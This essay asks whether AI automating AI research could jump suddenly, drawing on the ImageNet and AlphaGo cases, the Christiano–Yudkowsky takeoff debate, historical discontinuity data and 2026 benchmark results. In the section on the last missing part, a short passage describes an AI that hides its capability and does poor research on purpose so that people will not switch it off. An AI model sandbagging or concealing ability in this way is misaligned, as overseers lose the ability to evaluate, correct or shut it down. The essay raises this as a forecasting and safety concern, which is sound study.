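# Whether the automation of AI research could arrive as a sudden catch-up jump

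## Catch-up jumps and how they happened in Go and image recognition

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their existing models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and sort through results, and human researchers decide what to do with the output. The models' share of this work may grow a little each year, so that anyone who follows the field can see what is coming. It may also stay small for years and then become the larger share within months, because someone finally makes a serious effort to apply to AI research methods that already work well elsewhere. Image recognition changed abruptly in this way in 2012, as did the board game Go between 2015 and 2017, and each field made several years' worth of ordinary progress at once.

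AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and judging the results. A lagging domain is a field in which AI performs well below what existing general methods could achieve with more attention, meaning the people, money, computing power and testing that go into making AI good at that field. Neglect is a lack of attention. A catch-up jump is the sudden rise in a field's results when someone first seriously applies to it a method that is already strong elsewhere.

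A jump is a one-time rise in a field's level of performance, while an acceleration is a lasting rise in its rate of progress. Suppose a field gains two points a year on some test. If it jumps by twenty points and then goes back to gaining two a year, it stays ten years ahead of its old path. If instead its yearly gain doubles to four points, no single year stands out, but after ten years the field is also twenty points ahead, and the gap keeps widening. Both can happen together, as they did in image recognition.

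Greater ability can make a model more useful for research, and greater usefulness can quicken the pace of AI progress. Ability is what a model can do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, or with a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Usefulness is how much research work the model saves or adds. One measure of it is labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. Pace is how fast AI systems improve as a result. Part of that improvement comes from better methods, whose value researchers often state as a compute multiplier. A method with a multiplier of two gives the same result as training with twice the computing power.

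A jump could occur at any link in this chain. Ability could jump, as it did in Go. Ability could also rise steadily while usefulness jumps, if a model's help is worth having only once it is reliable enough. Pace could then jump too, or barely change, depending on what research needs besides labour. A jump in usefulness can also appear as an acceleration in pace, because if a laboratory suddenly gets twice as much research done each month and keeps that up, its AI systems improve faster from then on.

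### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, built a yardstick for abrupt progress of any sort, from ship sizes to explosives. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years that the earlier trend would have needed to cover the same ground, less the years that actually went by:

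$$J = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the last record before the event, at time $t_0$; $x_1$ is the new record, at time $t_1$; and $r$ is the average yearly progress up to $x_0$. In the group's example, the record is 600 units, progress has averaged two units a year, and a new record of 800 units comes five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

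The group reports a jump only when it exceeds ten years of progress, and calls it large if it reaches a hundred. It labels a jump robust if the earlier data also showed a clear trend, since a new point that misses a line drawn through two or three scattered points is not surprising. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of scale and starting point. In both image recognition and Go, those choices change the measured size of the jump by years.

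### Image recognition in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million images that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, researchers held a yearly contest on part of it, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained its program on the same images and took the same test on images held back from training. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this made rival designs directly comparable on a scale nobody had managed before. A program could give five labels for each image, and the judges marked it wrong only if none was correct.

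*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best program of 2010 mislabelled 28.2% of the images and the best of 2011 mislabelled 25.8%. Both fed image features designed by hand into a fairly simple classifier. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a program now known as AlexNet, which mislabelled 16.4%. The runner-up, which still used the older approach, mislabelled 26.2%. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across an image and so learns its own features from the raw pixels. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million adjustable parameters, trained on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel.

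How many years of progress was that? AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three answers, because error rates do not improve along a straight line. Going from 50% wrong to 49% is easier than halving an error of 2%, so equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps in difficulty. The logarithm of the error and its reciprocal (one divided by the error) both allow for this, and AI Impacts finds them more plausible than the raw figure. Putting the three winning scores into the formula reproduces its results:

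| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress | Less the one year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | about 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | about 4 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | about 6 |

None of these estimates reaches the ten-year threshold, and all of them rest on a trend measured over a single interval between two contests. If the 2012 runner-up shows the level that the older methods had reached by then, those methods had improved by one percentage point a year since 2010, not 2.4. AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points would then equal almost ten years of progress, even in raw error. I would therefore treat "three to six years" as correct only to an order of magnitude.

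The winning error then fell faster, to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, which was below a trained human's error rate of roughly 5%. On the logarithmic scale, the error fell nearly six times as fast between 2012 and 2015 as between 2010 and 2011. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the competition also drew more teams, with 24 in 2013 compared with 21 in the three previous years combined, and that the vast majority of the 2013 teams used deep convolutional networks. Shortly before this, the computer scientist Ernest Davis had said his impression was that the best vision software tends to level off considerably below human ability.

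### Go from 2015 to 2017

Go has a much longer record. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and a weaker player may start with extra stones to even the game. Among amateurs, one extra stone is worth about one rank, so it serves as a unit of strength. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) combined evidence from prize contests, online rankings and programmers' recollections, and found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since the 1980s. Progress was uneven from year to year. In one prize contest, the handicap that the best program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and over another period of three years it did not fall at all. But the average rate held for three decades. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from the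 level of a human beginner to beyond the best human.

The last part of that climb was fast. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program named AlphaGo that combined neural networks with tree search, the standard method of exploring possible continuations of a game. One network proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo went through several versions in two years, and writers often confuse them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated them all on the Elo scale, on which a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their games. A lead of 200 points means about three wins in four. On the same scale, DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at about 1,900. The last column below divides each version's lead over Crazy Stone by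 200 points, which is roughly a year of progress before AlphaGo.

| Program | Known for | Chips used in the rating games | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 48 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) | 3,739 | 9 |
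| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | learned with no human games, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 16 |

The figure of 200 points a year comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who calculated the size of the jump during a long written debate in September 2021 about how suddenly AI will advance (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021)). He did this in a chat and invited corrections, but I follow his calculation here because I know of no fuller one. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* records that AI Impacts had listed Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to measure.

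Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. The best programs of 2012 played at about the fourth or fifth amateur rank. About four years later, AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger, close to the trend of one stone a year. DeepMind's best later system added about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power, so he estimated that the system was five or six years ahead of the trend.

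His second estimate used Elo ratings. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above "the 2012 system", which is sixteen years of progress at 200 points a year. Only about five years had passed, so the system was eleven years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for the stronger hardware used during play, and some more because programs that play mostly against themselves get inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later edit he gave ten years as his overall best guess, and Christiano agreed that this "is just a lot bigger than 5".

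Two of the systems in this calculation are labeled slightly inaccurately. Christiano calls the best one AlphaZero, a later program that also plays chess and shogi, but the chart he links to is for AlphaGo Zero. This does not affect his numbers, but the other label matters more. Only one program on that chart, Crazy Stone, is 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero, and DeepMind rated the 2015 version of it. Counting from 2015, only about two years had passed, so the lead before any deductions is fourteen years instead of eleven. Some of the extra three years comes from Go programs falling behind their own trend when their progress slowed just before AlphaGo, but the correction still raises the estimate.

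Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field and Christiano's opponent in the debate, distrusted handicap stones altogether as a measure of progress. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people had measured it in pawn handicaps. He argued that Elo is the obvious scale, and that anyone who picks another one afterward may have searched for a measure that makes the past look predictable. He also suspected that ranks near the top are closer together in stones than in Elo, which would make AlphaGo's gain look smaller. Finally, he doubted that the older programs had deserved their amateur ranks, which might have come from narrow test conditions such as timed games.

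Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed amount of Elo, 230 points by DeepMind's conversion, and that the graph of one stone a year was older than AlphaGo. That rebuts the charge of hindsight. But after this exchange he redid the calculation in Elo, and his estimate doubled. About two years of the increase come from a small change in the assumed trend. At 230 points a year, 3,200 points is fourteen years of progress, and at 200 it is sixteen. Since rounding the trend differently moves the estimate by two years, it is too imprecise to settle whether Go was seven years ahead or twelve.

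Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the ratings to human strength, because self-play alone makes ratings unrealistically high. AlphaGo Zero's rating, at the top of the scale, is less reliable because it is based only on games against other programs, most of them earlier versions of AlphaGo.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had raised a different doubt just before the match with Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), he argued that a trend set by small teams on modest machines is a poor guide to what a large team on a huge cluster should achieve, so it has to be adjusted for effort, data and hardware before any result is called a break from it. DeepMind had fifteen to twenty people on AlphaGo. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, while Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than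 about 36 ordinary processors. In DeepMind's tests, the added hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 on a single GPU, only slightly above Crazy Stone, to well over 3,000 on the full cluster. Other teams were also making progress, and a Facebook program with neural networks had gained two or three ranks within a few months. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year off.

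Brundage was right about AlphaGo Fan, and Christiano's measurement in stones also puts the first AlphaGo not far off the trend. Brundage's point about hardware applies less to the versions that came after he wrote. AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee and rated over 1,400 points higher, so the hardware it played on cannot explain the difference. But AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games against itself over forty days, which no individual hobbyist could have paid for.

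Subtracting the effect of hardware and staff makes sense for judging how clever AlphaGo's algorithms were. For AI R&D, however, the relevant question is whether a field can change abruptly, and a sudden arrival of staff and hardware is part of how a catch-up jump happens. Without the adjustment, Go jumped by something like ten years over a period of about two years.

### What the two cases had in common

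Neither jump needed a new principle. Researchers had used convolutional networks on small images such as faces in the 1990s, and AlexNet's makers trained a much bigger one on far more data. Go then borrowed from image recognition. Silver and colleagues based the design of AlphaGo Zero's network on the best image classifiers of the day, and in their tests, replacing AlphaGo's older network with the new kind added over 600 Elo points by itself, equal to three years of progress at the old rate. Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, stresses that AlphaGo contained very little that was new to AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". But the borrowing took skill. Brundage points out that leading members of the AlphaGo team were experts in computer Go and devised its pair of networks for the game. The automation of AI research has plenty of related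 work to borrow from, since general-purpose models already do skilled work in programming and other fields that call for much the same abilities.

Both fields also had a score that a machine could check. A finished game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn from every result without a human judging them. ImageNet supplied a correct label for each picture, and its held-out test showed clearly which method was best, which is probably why nearly everyone changed methods within a year. AI research meets this condition in part. Many of its jobs are well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be checked, such as making a program run faster. But there is no such score for research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and results deserve further work.

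Resources rose suddenly in both cases. Go received more staff and machines, while image recognition benefited from a growing supply of labelled pictures and cheap parallel computing, although the winning team had only three members. Based on the hardware tests, Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, better hardware might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman level in one leap. The longer people wait to work on a field while general methods and machines improve, the further it can advance when they try. AI companies already spend heavily on AI research, so a rise of the same proportions would be hard to repeat there, although a company could quickly move a large amount of computing power from other uses to automated research.

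The remaining factor is the small amount of earlier effort. Before AlphaGo, individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, according to Grace's 2013 survey. Christiano says so much progress was easily available because there had been "extremely little investment" in the game. Image recognition fits less well, because it was an established academic subject with able researchers, though they had neglected one approach, large networks trained on GPUs.

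Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked hard on it for decades. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump it mentions, in 2008, was worth four years. That jump is partly an artefact, because the organisation that kept the ratings moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a strong new program took the lead. The average program on its list gained 120 points, more than two years' worth of progress.

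Chess alone does not prove that steady attention prevents jumps. Chess programs were also closer to their ceiling when neural networks arrived, and Issawiki raises but does not answer the question of whether Go would have jumped if there had been money in playing it well. But AI research seems to differ most from Go in 2015 in the effort it receives, since the companies that make the general methods are also the main users of AI for this work and have strong reasons to want it to succeed.

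## The case that heavy attention rules out a jump

Paul Christiano has made the fullest argument that heavy effort, like that going into AI research, prevents jumps. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano also offered an explanation for the exceptions, including Go.

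### A worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* is about the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. In a fast takeoff, a small group makes a breakthrough and leaves everyone else behind. In a slow takeoff, change speeds up continuously across the economy or a large firm. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff means growth about six times as fast as today's.

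The argument needs a second premise, because a slightly worse version of something can be worthless, like a bridge that stops a metre short of the far bank. Christiano therefore adds that an AI slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Similarly, he argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up progress by the time the better AI arrives.

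In the transcript that he and colleagues published, Christiano proposed measuring this directly. Researchers could give each AI system the task of making further AI progress without human help, then record how long it took and how good the results were. He expected continuous improvement however he looked at it. He also suggested one number for each system, the time it would need to improve itself to the point of runaway growth, and guessed that this time halves about once a year. Ajeya Cotra, the third participant, had asked Christiano and Yudkowsky about values between two years and two hours. Going from two years to two hours takes thirteen halvings, or thirteen years at Christiano's rate. That is probably too long even on his own view, since AI that speeds up research would also speed up the halving. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system would come before the two-hour system, but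 he doubted that the gap would be more than two years.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. A quantity that nobody is trying to raise can change very fast once there is pressure to raise it. People who build AI will be trying to make it useful, so he expected usefulness to rise much more steadily. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies that care about profit would leave such an easy gain for years.

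Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people optimise for general ability on purpose, but he saw no reason to conclude that a system with most of the ability would appear first and have a modest share of the effect.

### From innovation to industry

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a lack of earlier investment, and he generalised this into a contrast between innovations and industries. An innovation begins with a few people and a crude prototype, and it can improve abruptly because so little work has gone into it. But the prototype usually has little effect on the world. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and Christiano thought this was closely connected to how few people had worked on it. Once a technology becomes valuable, it attracts money and staff, the easy gains are used up, and progress becomes steadier.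 On this view, large jumps seldom occur in technologies that are already important.

By 2021 he regarded deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a typical growing industry. He noted that new ideas were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme jump that was plausible, and stressed that even the bomb took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he estimated accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

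Yudkowsky objected that even financial markets move abruptly, despite the attention they get. Share prices had just fallen sharply over Evergrande, a Chinese company whose troubles he had been reading about for weeks. Markets had also reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis. He asked why a much smaller number of AI companies should spot every opportunity early if thousands of investors with money at stake could miss public information. The comparison is imperfect, because a price can move as soon as people change their minds, whereas developers have to build a new AI ability. But the objection does identify a weakness, since attention helps only if some of it goes to the right approach, which did not happen in image recognition before 2012.

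Christiano agreed that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast". His confidence therefore rests on the belief that AI research differs from Go in how much effort it attracts and how much it matters. Even so, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

### How retesting limits the hidden gain

A simple illustration with invented figures shows how attention could prevent a jump. Suppose that the general ability of AI doubles every 105 days. Suppose also that a particular field benefits only when someone makes a serious attempt to apply the latest general methods to it. Between attempts, an unused gain builds up. If $T$ is the time since the last attempt, in days, the hidden gain is

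$$G = 2^{T/105}$$

| Time since the last serious attempt | Doublings | Hidden gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| One year | 3.5 | 11 times |
| Four years | 13.9 | about 15,000 times |

A company that retests its models on research every six weeks would never find them more than about a third better than last time, but if it waited four years between tests, it would find them vastly better.

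The same idea explains why Go's jump was so large when measured in years. Let the general methods improve at a rate $g$ and the field's own specialised methods at a slower rate $r$, from the same starting level. After $T$ years of neglect, someone switches to the general methods. The formula for the size of a jump then becomes

$$J = \frac{gT}{r} - T = T\left(\frac{g}{r} - 1\right)$$

If a field neglects general methods for four years, those methods would have to improve three and a half times as fast as the field's own to produce a ten-year jump. If it neglects them for only six weeks, they would have to improve 88 times as fast. If the field adopts every general improvement immediately, $r$ equals $g$ and the jump is zero, however fast both are rising.

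The illustration assumes that the field would benefit fully from every general improvement, which is doubtful for a skill such as research judgement. It also assumes that general ability rises smoothly. A new method can raise it suddenly, and frequent testing would then reveal the jump promptly but not prevent it. The illustration further assumes that each test is a serious attempt. Running a new model with unsuitable settings nominally counts as attention but can miss most of the gain.

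### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano's appeal to history can be checked by counting past jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search through 37 technological trends, or 38 in the project's full tally. The researchers found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Four sped up crossings of the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Three were extraordinarily large structures or vehicles: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge. The others were the nuclear bomb, the Paris Gun of the First World War and a ceramic superconductor.

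AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that 12 of 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. That averages about one chance in a thousand per year for a given trend. Go's jump, at around ten years, would fall far below that threshold. With the threshold at ten years, 16 of the 38 trends had a clear jump. Both shares are loose upper bounds on how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain them.

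Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, including unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view, since a ship's owners want profit more than length. The Great Eastern apparently never filled its cargo holds. The Germans built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and its record altitude was a by-product.

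However, AI Impacts did not sort its trends by how much money or staff they had received, and Grace lists it as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them. The individual cases give mixed evidence. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and produced a bomb with thousands of years' worth of progress in energy per unit of weight. Heavy spending did not prevent that jump and probably helped cause it. Yet it is unclear whether the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, which supports Christiano's claim that early versions of an innovation are less impressive by the measures that matter most.

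The record contains only two trends from AI, chess and image recognition, and neither jumped by ten years. Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes of pace. Of the fifteen trends that sped up or slowed down sharply, fourteen did so at least once at the same time as a jump. The history suggests that large jumps are uncommon, but it cannot show how much attention reduces their frequency. Recent AI tests are more direct evidence, because companies were already working hard on the abilities being tested.

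### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests from ARC Prize, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of short turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for the better of the two models. On 1 June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The July scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November figure of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, along with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

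A score between 0 and 100% tends to rise slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle, so the table also gives the odds, which are the score divided by its distance from 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup | Odds | Odds compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 1 to 232 | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 to 66 | 3.5 times |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1 to 12 | 5.5 times |
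| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 | 5.1 times |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 | 3.9 times |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 to 1 | 2.2 times |

On the odds scale, the records rise steeply, in steps of similar size until the last. Claude Opus 5 set its record unusually early, only fifteen days after the previous one. Its gain of 22.4 points would have taken about 135 days at the average rate since 1 June, so the formula gives a jump of four months. That is far smaller than Go's ten years, but it is half the eight months in which scores on this test went from near zero to 79%.

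Even that jump came partly from how ARC Prize ran the test. Its standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), dated 29 July, describes letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material when it ran out of room. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with 7.8% on the official setup. (The tripling in OpenAI's title presumably starts from a different baseline.) Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and were not designed for the test. An OpenAI model from early July could therefore already beat the record that Anthropic set later that month, but for about three weeks its public score greatly understated what it could do.

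The episode partly supports the retesting argument. Rival companies cared enough about the score to find the hidden gain within weeks. But an official test had not revealed the gain, which was much larger than the 1.3 times in the illustration. The setup also mattered for the next record, as GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features.

The older tests in the series were well known, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading laboratories published ARC-AGI results when they released models in 2025. The new games also drew intense attention. ARC Prize published nineteen ARC-AGI-3 scores between 9 July and 17 November, about one a week. Before March, though, the companies may have put little work into having models explore unfamiliar games. If so, some of the rise was a small catch-up that began once the test exposed the gap. High scores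 on the earlier puzzles did not carry over automatically. In November, a small model from the company Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, which suggests that familiarity with the games was not the whole explanation.

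The first test in the series is a harder case for Christiano. Chollet (2024) recalled that the best general models had taken four years to climb from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. At the old rate of 1.25 points a year, that gain would have taken more than half a century. Assuming steady progress exaggerates the jump, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice problems. But the main cause was a new method, in which models work through a problem at length before answering. The method came from one of the companies that had invested most in general models. The series became an industry standard only in 2025, so one could say that the test had received little attention, but it is much harder to say that of reasoning.

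### Mathematics

AI companies had also worked for years on mathematics, where the problems are closer to research. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take experts weeks. The benchmark was plainly not neglected, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) discloses that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

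In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, although technical errors affected eight of the 48. That autumn, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of a Google model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 88% for Claude Fable 5, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the model of that name.

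The rise from 19% to 88% is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version on the day it published Fable 5's score. All models did better on the corrected version. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve of the original fifty problems and removed seven, so 31 were sound from the start. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% corresponds to nine solved problems, which would be about 30% of the sound ones even if all nine were among them. So the corrections could explain a rise from 19% to about 30%, but the rest reflects better models.

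It is hard to tell from these scores whether that remainder was a jump, because the two models are more than half a year apart. The rise from 30% to 88% multiplied the odds of a correct answer by seventeen. The odds then rose about another sixfold by September, in less than half the time. If OpenAI used the same 41 private problems as Epoch, that second rise amounts to four more correct answers. The scores fit a steep but continuous rise at least as well as a single jump.

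Results on open problems look more dramatic. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

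A famous problem is either open or solved, so each success looks abrupt even if the ability behind it has grown steadily. The benchmark shows some of that earlier growth. Models were already solving a few research-level problems in 2025, though less capably than in 2026. The Navier–Stokes result also reflects a sudden increase in effort, since 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of total running time. AI companies had already given mathematics plenty of attention, but probably no single problem had received nearly that much effort before.

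### The gradualist reply

A defender of Christiano can accept nearly all of this. On ARC-AGI-3, models scored 1.5% and 7.8% before one scored 30%, as he would expect. New tests also make progress look more abrupt than it is. Their designers pick tasks that current models fail and retire them once models succeed, so each test covers the period when scores rise fastest. And a score on puzzle games is more like the length of a ship than the profit from its voyages, so jumps in it should be common and tell us little about jumps in economic value.

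Fast progress is consistent with Christiano's theory, which always predicted continuous acceleration. Thousands of researchers with growing budgets ought to produce rapid improvement. AI companies already spend heavily on agents for research, so he would expect these agents to improve in the same way, with each new system somewhat better than the last.

This reply preserves the claim about the shape of progress but makes it much less reassuring. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score rose from 1.5% to 62.7% in three months. If AI's contribution to research followed the same curve, it would go from marginal to major in three months, and the formula might not register a jump. Frequent tests would warn people but leave them little time to act.

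Heavy attention also doesn't stop a company from finding a new method that raises ability abruptly, as happened with o3 on the first ARC-AGI test. If the tests are good, attention does prevent unused gains from building up over many years, which is what caused the jump in Go. Even this depends on how broadly the field is defined, because a company can work hard on AI research in general and still neglect an important part of it.

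## The case that a jump remains possible

A jump could still happen in several ways. An otherwise complete AI might get its last missing part, or someone might try a technique that a busy field has overlooked. Models might learn to improve on the job, as people do. Or a different kind of AI might replace language models altogether. The main arguments for these possibilities date from 2021 and 2025, and AI progress has since sped up. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Language models produced that acceleration, so it supports some of these arguments and weakens others.

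### The last missing part

In his running commentary on *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argues that a slightly worse version of a technology need not have nearly as much effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights, for example, need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence. He points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. No other primate can learn to drive with only ten times a human's accident rate, even though driving seems to depend mostly on sight and spatial skill.

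Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if it is 1.001 times the size. A reactor just short of that threshold existed about an hour before the first working one. He thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, and expects the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement to be closer to a month, or even an hour, than to five years.

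In AI research, this would mean that models give little help until some final change lets them carry on the work by themselves. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if the decisive system were a strange, powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate much AI research, because earlier versions were bad at it or because large companies had not adopted them.

He uses self-driving cars as an example of slow approval, not of a missing part. He imagines a company whose AI is about to end the world. The same technology could drive a car properly, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Powerful AI might therefore have little effect on the economy beforehand. AI research doesn't face this delay, because a laboratory needs no regulator's permission to let a model write its training code. Research inside the laboratories is therefore one of the first places where a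 new ability would make a difference, and outsiders might not see it.

An AI could also hide what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI that expects people to switch it off if they learn how capable it is, so it pretends to be less intelligent until it no longer has to. If a model deliberately did poor research, retesting it every six weeks would not reveal that its ability had improved. But laboratories train their models to do research well, so the model would have to keep doing poor research even while training rewarded it for better work.

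Yudkowsky extended his doubts about investors' foresight with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something people could find out but few yet know. As Yudkowsky reads him, Christiano assumes that there are no secrets on the path to powerful AI, so nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky argues that in a world that efficient, vaccine factories would have been ready on the first day of Covid. He accepts that AI might turn out like chipmaking, where many rivals add small improvements along a known route, and objects only to treating this as the default.

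Christiano agreed that a single AI project often starts working only when someone supplies a missing trick. He thought this would seldom happen to the leading projects, which had already used the easy tricks. He also predicted that there would be bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and that they would speed up coding very significantly before anything more dramatic happened. OpenAI had just released its coding model Codex, which he thought was not yet useful.

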